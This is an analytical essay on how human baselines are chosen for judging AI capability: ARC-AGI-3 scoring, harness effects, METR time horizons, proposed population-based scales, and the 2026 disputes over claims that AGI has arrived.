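ARC-AGI-3, the set of interactive puzzles on which Astra did so well, has one of the best-documented human baselines of any AI benchmark. It therefore shows how much the choice of people and conditions matters even when researchers choose carefully. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, built the benchmark around his idea that intelligence is the efficient acquisition of skills. A player gets no instructions, only a grid of coloured cells, and can press a few keys or click on a cell.

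According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation recruited 486 members of the public for tests at a centre in San Francisco. Each received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and about 20 minutes to play it.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, meaning that each game was solved by somebody, not that a typical person can solve them all. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two out of fourteen solved the hardest.

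A rule of this kind can also admit some very hard games by chance. If only 10% of the public could solve a certain game, at least two people on a panel of ten would solve it about 26% of the time. The foundation would then correctly count the game as solvable by humans, even though nine people in ten would fail.

A stronger incentive, such as a prize of $500 per game, might have produced a noticeably higher human level. The median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed seem to have given up long before their time ran out. A player who was stuck could earn $5 sooner by moving on to an easier game. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, but this couldn't remove every effect of the payment scheme.

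### From solved games to a human score

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, its score is

(human actions / model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. An action is a key press or click, and thinking costs nothing. Later levels count for more, and a model that doesn't finish a game can't get full marks for it.

The number of actions used as the human standard depends on which person sets it. Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and a model completes it in 40.

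| Person who sets the standard | Human actions | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best player | 20 | 25% |
| Second-best player (the rule until April 2026) | 30 | 56% |
| Median player among those who finished (the current rule) | 40 | 100% |

When an even number of players finish, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, so the last row has 40 actions. If it counted all ten players, the median player wouldn't have finished, and the model would have beaten that person however many actions it took.

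ARC Prize stopped using the second-best player as the standard because one lucky early choice could set a score that nobody else could reach by reasoning. It says this change, together with a small rise in the maximum score, added only about half a percentage point to results, but models in April were still scoring below 1%. The effect on a model that plays nearly as well as people could be much larger, as the example shows.

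The average person scores far less than 100% under these rules. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%. People who fail to finish a game lose marks for every level they miss. Slow players can also lose more than fast players can gain, because scores are squared and capped. If three people finish a level in 20, 40 and 80 actions, they score 115%, 100% and 25%. Their average is 80%, although the middle player matches the standard.

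A model that scored 60% would therefore be above the average tester but well below the benchmark's standard for human efficiency. momom2, a pseudonymous critic, calls the original contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get the result it wanted. The criticism is partly fair, because the 100% isn't an average human score. But people still averaged 48% when AI scored under 1%, so the foundation was right that people were much better at the time.

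### One model, two scores

That lead disappeared within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation doesn't publish. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that controls a model's tools, memory and number of attempts.

With the foundation's standard harness, a model can keep notes it chooses to write, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI had complained about this in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games. The model had to work out the game again at every turn, and the harness deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%.

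ARC Prize now tests models under both conditions. Its second harness lets a model use its developer's own system for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations. With this harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one. It was also nearly four times as fast with the second harness on the games it solved with both.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to treating the higher score as Astra's own. Earlier tests by ARC Prize gave good reason to distrust special harnesses. A harness that researchers had designed around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the people who designed the harness.

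This objection is weaker for the harness that gave Astra 99.9%. The harness supplies memory, and people in the testing centre could also remember why they had made their last move. It would be very strange to test a person by erasing their reasoning after every move. OpenAI also says the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The 99.9% is therefore the better figure for comparing Astra with people. For comparing models from different companies under the same rules, the 62.7% is better.

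Neither harness exactly reproduces the human conditions. ARC Prize says its testers had no scratch pad, but even the standard harness lets a model keep written notes, which Astra wrote in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. The models receive each picture as text, while people see colours. The official rules also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, whereas people stop when they give up or run out of time.

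Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because developers increasingly don't disclose the parts or make them separable. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This is hardly a problem for someone who wants to know what work a system can do, since an accountant can do more with a calculator. It matters much more to someone who wants to know how intelligent the model itself is.

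### What Astra beat

With either harness, Astra scores higher than the average tester's 48%. The comparison is inexact because the 48% is for the public games and Astra's scores are for the semi-private ones. But the foundation says it made the semi-private games harder for people as well as for AI, so the average person would probably score below 48% on them.

With the harness that keeps its reasoning, Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The baseline leaves out people who didn't finish a level, so on hard levels Astra was beating the typical successful player, which is a higher standard than the typical person. By the measure the foundation had chosen in advance, Astra learned these games at least as efficiently as people.

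The result would be different if the measure were money. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for a solution, so even a successful attempt cost roughly a twentieth as much as Astra's. ARC Prize also estimates that the brain's energy costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. On ARC-AGI-2, a model had already become cheaper than people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, while people earned $5 per task on top of an attendance fee.

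Prior practice is harder to compare than money. The testers had never seen the games, but many had presumably played other video games for years. A model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmarks' colour code without being told it. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising answers, but it can't ensure that people and models have had the same practice.

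### A representative sample of adults

One remedy is to define a human group in advance and use it for every test. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They specify adults because many abilities mature late, and they require schooling because real work often depends on what people learn at school.

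The sample would take tests of ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Problem solving and social cognition draw on several of the other faculties. People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Researchers would keep the tasks private and have an independent organisation check the results. They would then report the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty.

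A system might be at the 99th percentile for memory and the 20th for attention. Researchers can report this profile without combining the ten faculties into one score, which avoids most of the weighting problem. They still have to decide how to weight the tests within each faculty, such as when they combine several memory tests into one memory score.

The proposal would fix many of the faults that Wei and colleagues found. A large, representative sample is much better than five graduate students, and testing everyone on the same tasks makes the scores comparable. But the education requirement excludes a large share of the world's adults, and the sample would have to represent a particular country or group of countries. The researchers could defend either choice, but another team could reasonably choose differently and get a different human level.

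A typical person also falls below the median on at least one faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one in 1,024 of the people who set the human level would meet this standard. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, the share would be only one in eleven.

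The standard is still useful, since a machine with no weak faculty would be valuable. But a system can fall short of it and still have more consistent abilities than most people. The framework is also more a plan than a finished test. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still lack good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### The whole world as a baseline

Romero and colleagues would replace the single human level with a scale based on everyone in the world. If p is the share of the world's people who would succeed at a task, the level of the task is

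L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one person in 100 can do is at level 2. A model that reliably succeeds at level 2 can do what only 1% of people can. Nobody has to decide whether the average adult or the expert represents humanity, because both have a place on the same scale.

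The base should depend on the ability. An earlier framework, ADeLe, has written rules for rating how much of an ability a task demands, from 0 to 5 and above. Its designers assumed that each step up makes success about ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues compared the ratings with estimates of how many people would succeed. For volume, roughly the amount of material a task involves, each step made success about 32 times rarer. For knowledge, it was only about 5.1 times rarer. The same task rarity therefore gives different levels:

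| Ability | Base | Level of a task that 1 person in 100 can do | People who can do a level-3 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 2.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Volume | 32 | 1.3 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1.6 | about 1 in 4,900 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 2.8 | about 1 in 130 |

Equal ratings can correspond to very different shares of people. If a model is rated 3 for both volume and knowledge, its ability to handle volume would be about 250 times rarer among people than its knowledge.

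The method works badly for some abilities. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the estimated success rate hardly changed as the ratings rose, which gives a logarithm base close to 1. The levels become enormous when the base is just above 1 and are undefined when it is exactly 1. For understanding other minds, the tasks rated harder even appeared easier for people, probably because there were so few such tasks. Romero and colleagues recommend revising the ratings and finding harder tasks.

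A more basic difficulty is that nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's people. Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate what share of people worldwide would answer a question correctly. They gave the models the question, the success rate of people who had answered it in school tests, the UK Biobank and other sources, and a description of those people.

To check this method, they hid the result for a full sample and had the models predict it from the result for one subgroup, such as younger people. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when assuming that the full sample would do as well as the subgroup.

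They did much worse on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The average error was 12 to 16 points, and the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was around 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted success rates had a correlation of about 0.83 with the full sample's, so the language models seem to have made the ranking of questions by difficulty less accurate.

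Even the good result doesn't show that the models can predict success rates for the whole world. The check tested whether they could extrapolate from some of the test-takers to all of them, but the world includes billions of people unlike any of those test-takers. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have a Western bias and that the models' errors grew with cultural distance. Small errors also matter most for rare abilities. If 5% of people would succeed at a task and a model estimates 1%, the error is only 4 percentage points, but with a base of 10 the level changes from 1.3 to 2.

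Rarity is also different from difficulty. About 5.5 million people speak Finnish, or roughly one person in 1,500. With a base of 10, understanding a simple Finnish sentence would be at level 3.2, although small children in Finland can do it. The scale can measure precisely how rare an ability is among people, but not whether it is rare because it takes great intelligence or because few people had a reason to learn it.

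Prunty and colleagues base the levels in their profiles for employers on a rough sense of how many adults would meet each demand. This approach is less precise, but it is simpler and doesn't depend on using language models to estimate the abilities of people nobody has tested.

### Skilled working time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses time instead of a test score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by how long tasks take human experts. The usual version is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results on software tasks, which we can write as

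chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's horizon and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h were 27 hours and β were 1, the model would complete 96% of one-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take 6 hours 45 minutes, and 21% of 100-hour tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reached a time horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and METR finds that it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 27 hours are the expert's working time, and a model may need much less.

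Time is an attractive unit because it keeps its meaning when models improve. A benchmark stops being informative once models score close to 100%, but researchers can always extend a time scale by adding longer tasks. An employer can also understand 27 hours of skilled work more easily than a score of 57% or a level of 2.8.

But the hours still depend on who is timed. If a specialist needs two hours for a task and a good programmer new to the subject needs six, timing the programmer instead would triple the task's measured length. If this held for every task, the model's horizon would triple too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers.

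ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours could be about 4 hours or 23. METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded, much as ARC Prize uses only people who finished a level. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

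The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of where they stand relative to people. ErnestScribbler mentions that the trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. Checking this would require data that METR hasn't published.

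Many of the human times are estimates. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, because timing long tasks takes so much skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half for one full-time employee. As models improve, researchers need longer tasks, so human baselines become more expensive when they matter most.

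The time a task takes people also doesn't correspond evenly to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steadily. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

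People fail at tasks too, so a 50% success rate isn't a human level either. If experts complete only 40% of 16-hour tasks in the time available, a model that completes 50% outperforms them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore looks for the task length at which a model's success rate equals people's. METR has played down its own data on human success rates because the participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks.

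That weakness greatly affects the answer. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would match them only on tasks of up to 35.9 minutes, compared with the more than 800,000 years in the title. When the success rates of people and models fall at similar speeds as tasks get longer, a small change in either can greatly shift the task length at which they meet.

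METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin points out that a computer can score them, that they involve no other people or agents, and that mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. These data cover what the companies' staff actually do with AI, so they are more relevant to employers, but they include no controlled comparison with people doing the same tasks.

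METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. Working time is a poor measure of difficulty here, because a good researcher might think of a useful evaluation in an hour while a bad one might not think of any in a year.

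## Does the single yardstick mislead debates about AI?

People who argue in public about whether AI has reached human level rarely say which tasks, people or test conditions they mean. Two disputes in 2026 show how much this matters. One began in a scientific journal in February, the other with a product launch in September.

### The claim in Nature

In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four academics come from philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, and refine it to require enough breadth (abilities in several domains) and enough depth (strong performance in each). They judge how much is enough by looking at clear cases, such as people. A pocket calculator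 fails because it has no breadth. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

They don't require perfection, mastery of every field or a brain-like design. They look instead for increasingly demanding evidence, in three tiers that Johnson describes for the University of California:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.
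- Expert level: gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers. The evidence for the superhuman tier is much better now than in February, because AI systems have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics.

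Much of the commentary answers objections:

| Objection to language models | Reply |
|---|---|
| They make things up | People have false memories and biases too |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They don't set their own goals | An oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent |
| They have no model of the world | They need only be able to predict what would happen if circumstances differed |
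| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year |

The reply about bodies is weaker than it looks. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story points out that the informal definition is about what people can do, which includes controlling their movements. The example of Hawking shows that someone can be brilliant without moving much, but not that a system that can't move matches people.

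The chess reply has a similar gap. The two masters play equally well, but someone choosing one to teach Go would pick the one who learned chess in a year. If intelligence includes learning quickly, as it does in Chollet's definition, the difference in data matters.

### What the critics said

Several critics thought that behaviour alone could not settle the question. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table, listing a reply to every possible message, could in principle pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

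Such a table could never exist. Even if messages were limited to 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, it would need 27¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴³, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this and says the size doesn't matter, because the example is meant to show only that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He is right, but good answers can still be strong evidence of it. A system small enough to build can't have stored every reply, so it must produce most of them some other way, and people disagree about how it does so.

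Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that only the human mind is a black box. On this view, engineers know that a language model works by statistical prediction of the next token, so they can explain its behaviour without supposing that it understands anything. But this explanation is too general to show how Claude found a chain of a thousand theta lifts, just as "neurons fire" doesn't explain how Riemann thought of his hypothesis. Taken strictly, the argument also implies that a complete science of the brain would remove the reason for calling people intelligent. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from people, but then a machine would have to meet a condition that people never had to meet.

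Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers trained these systems to produce language that looks like the product of thought, so it is circular to treat that appearance as evidence of thought. This is a good objection to the Turing test, which rewards sounding like a person. It has much less force against a computer-checked proof, because how the argument sounds doesn't affect whether it passes the check.

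The most detailed reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their letter to Nature. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening a term that used to mean robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

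That experiment is more useful than the look-up table because it gives researchers something they can measure again in newer models. Another part of the reply is now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues described AI's mathematical successes as isolated open problems, some of them unsolved only because they were obscure, but that description does not fit the results from October and November.

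### Facts and readings in the Nature dispute

The two sides would have agreed on most of what language models could and couldn't do in February. Chen and colleagues accept that models make things up, need more data than children and don't start work unprompted, and their critics accept that models score well on benchmarks. The main factual disagreement is about how well models perform in situations unlike their training, which both sides could test.

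The rest of the disagreement is about what the term means. Chen and colleagues require enough strong abilities to resemble the clear cases, which is a looser standard than any of the four readings in the first section. Maudlin also requires a process like the human one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues require reliability and self-directed goals, so they reject the claim if a system is seriously weak in either.

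The commentary's argument also doesn't fully support its title. A ten-year-old has general intelligence, but few people would say that a system matching a ten-year-old had reached the human level. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer to whether AI has reached it is yes in one sense and no in another.

In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one commenter called human intelligence an incoherent term. Like "game", Wittgenstein's example, it is a term people use easily but can't define. Another replied that a concept can be respectable without an agreed definition. That is true of everyday use, but anyone who uses human-level intelligence as a benchmark has to decide what counts as meeting it, just as a government that wanted to tax games would have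 to decide whether crosswords are games.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI but left readers to decide for themselves. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold the chips that trained Astra. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark scores and didn't use the term AGI.

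Huang had also used the term for a much smaller achievement. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, observed at the time that nobody could agree on what the claim meant. AGI could hardly have arrived both by March and in September unless Huang had changed the definition in between.

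AGI Society found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold in September, so it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed earlier. One is Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Another is the Robot Student Test, in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain, the comparison had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra had never been tested on several of the other proposed abilities.

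Most of the strong evidence came from a few kinds of test, mainly mathematics, programming and interactive puzzles. Astra had almost completely solved ARC Prize's puzzles with one of two harnesses, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the critics in the Nature dispute, answered within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet about AI's abilities at the end of 2027. They had agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning published proofs into a form a computer can check. Three others are writing Pulitzer-worthy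 books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and the scoring supports this. A system that did everything except the three prize-level tasks would score seven and fail, and almost every person alive would fail too. The list is a demanding and fairly concrete test of what AI can do, but it doesn't mark a human level.

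According to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of the ten. That count may be too low, since AI systems wrote the computer-checked versions of several of the autumn's proofs. However, nobody has published a full attempt at all ten by one model.

People disagreed even less about the facts here than in February, since everyone was looking at the same published scores. Brockman and Huang didn't say what they meant precisely enough for those scores to confirm or refute it, and Marcus chose a very strict interpretation. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which sets its standard at the level of a well-educated adult, so he has supported two thresholds that a system could easily reach years apart.

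### Judging a system by its worst mistake

Critics of the single yardstick say that it encourages people to dismiss a system because of one absurd failure. This criticism has some merit. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* begins by describing how Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked for a text of exactly 269 words, wrote 401. The same model could program in several languages and write letters in German and Japanese. No human upbringing would produce those skills alongside such a failure.

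An employer could learn a lot about a person from such a mistake. Suppose half of the applicants for a programming job are good at it, and 1% of good programmers and 20% of bad ones would miscount words this badly. An applicant who makes the mistake then has about a 5% chance of being good. Now suppose the figures for AI models are 15% and 20%, because models read text in chunks and have trouble counting words whether or not they can program. The same mistake would then lower the chance only from 50% to about 43%. An employer who judged models by the human figures would reject many good ones.

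These failures also go out of date quickly. A commenter on the same post tried the request on OpenAI's o3, which got the 269 words right. The commenter added that o3 did much better than earlier models on another writer's examples of surprising failures, published the day before o3's release. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that critics emphasized GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two, a sum that later models got right.

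But the inference is sometimes valid. One clear weakness refutes the claim that a system has reached the human level on the every-ability reading, however strong the system is elsewhere, while it barely matters on the total reading. People go wrong when they refute the first claim and then talk as though they had refuted the second. A single number makes this mistake easy, whereas a profile would record the miscount as a low score in one row.

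### Judging a system by its best result

The opposite mistake is to see one spectacular success and assume an AI's other abilities are at the same level. We often make this inference about people, and it usually works well enough. We assume that a woman who has just proved a famous theorem can also follow a map and remember what she did last week.

Because AI models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, a model that leads in mathematics probably beats older models at most other things too. But its success in mathematics doesn't show that it beats people at those other things. Claude Fable 5, for example, did brilliantly in algebra and very badly at AI research.

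Naam finds the same problem with forecasts based on benchmarks. He writes that the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. It also grew more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a detailed story from 2025 about how AI might quickly surpass people.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar but weaker argument from economic evidence. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is only a forecast, and even if AI is powerful, the gain could also be low because firms are slow to adopt it or regulators hold it back.

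The single yardstick contributes to this error, but it can hardly be the only cause. Huang had chips to sell, and a company that has just beaten a famous benchmark has an incentive to let customers assume its system can do more than the benchmark tested. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the stock market seemed not to react in September. Investors, at least, had apparently not treated the announcement as new information about what Astra could do.

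### Dangerous strengths that come early

A more serious criticism is that anyone who waits for human-level AI before worrying will miss abilities that are dangerous on their own. A model doesn't need a body, long-term memory or social skills to break into a computer.

The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, limited access to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In its June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Mythos Preview was not a human-level intelligence by any of the stricter readings, so a regulator whose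 powers began at human-level intelligence would have had no reason to act.

In describing savant systems, Schneider warned in general terms that a single yardstick can mislead debates about AI, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's concept of "strange intelligence" implies the same. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* argues that fixating on AGI makes it harder for regulators to deal with the AI that already exists.

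Still, the Mythos case shows that this mistake is avoidable. Anthropic judged one of the model's abilities dangerous and restricted the model without waiting to decide whether it was AGI. The charge is fair against people who use human-level intelligence as an alarm, but much less so against people who use it for something else and track hacking ability separately.

Announcing AGI too early can reassure people as much as announcing it too late. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and careers, warned earlier in 2026 that insisting AGI is already here makes it sound harmless. In *Do we already have AGI?*, he imagines people asking why everything hasn't changed if AGI is such a big deal. People who conclude that it isn't may pay less attention when much more capable systems appear.

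### Why the forecasts were wrong

If the single yardstick misleads people, it might also have made their predictions less accurate. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

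| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

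These forecasts are about particular tests and sums of money, not human-level intelligence, so a vague idea of the human level can't have made them too low.

Todd gives other explanations. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Suppose a model's score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 8% a year later. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 16%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but by then the first forecast will be far too low.

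The biggest forecasting miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's system solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

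This error counts against the critics of the yardstick. Someone who thought of intelligence as one quantity would have expected a model that excelled at difficult set problems to become good at open ones fairly soon. Todd treated them as two abilities that might arrive far apart in time, which is usually the more careful view, but it misled him in mathematics.

The single-quantity view has done less well outside mathematics. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast from the prediction that it would transform the world. He thinks the first was clearly right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd and most other forecasters had not expected large economic effects by now, but the yardstick could encourage the mistaken assumption that high test scores would quickly bring them.

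### In defence of one line

Alexander's letter is the fullest recent defence of treating intelligence as one quantity. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, so nobody can extend a line from animals through people to superintelligence. Alexander answers with a 2017 parody. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* argues in the same style that no machine could be larger than a person, because things are big in some ways and small in others. A snake, for example, is long but thin. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. Words like "big" and "intelligent" can be unclear in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones.

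The comparison is funny and mostly fair. It works for the cruise ship because the ship is bigger in every dimension anyone cares about. An AI system that was better than people at everything would likewise be more intelligent however we weighted its abilities. But a system that is far ahead of people in mathematics and far behind in plumbing is more like the snake, and current systems are uneven in this way.

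Alexander agrees that AI is uneven now. He expects it to keep improving until even its weak abilities exceed people's, and says critics have no good reason to think progress will stop just short of that point. This assumes that the weak abilities improve along with the rest, but a total score can rise while some abilities don't improve. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, GPT-5's total was more than twice GPT-4's, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

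Whether one line is good enough also depends on how long a period it covers. Take the imagined system from the first section, whose abilities ranged from 30 to 200 when a typical adult scores 100, and suppose that every score rises by 20 points a year. Its arithmetic, now at 200, passed the human level five years ago, and its ability to learn a job, now at 30, will pass it in three and a half years, so the whole crossing takes eight and a half years. On a chart covering a thousand years, the crossing would look like a single point, and readers could treat it as one without losing anything. But for a government planning the next two years, the system would be above the human level in some ways and below it in others for the whole period.

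One commenter on the intelligence-scale graphs puts this argument more simply, saying that a graph with one line will have served its purpose if AI goes from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. The post's author, who expects AI to remain much better at some abilities than at closely related ones, replies that one line would still describe the change poorly.

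The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared human-level intelligence to a destination that is clear from afar but has vague borders. A family driving from Edinburgh to London doesn't need to know exactly where London begins until it gets close. On this view, the term did little harm in 2005, when AI was far from human level in every sense of the term. It causes more trouble now because a system can be past human level in one sense and years short of it in another.

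### Replacing people altogether

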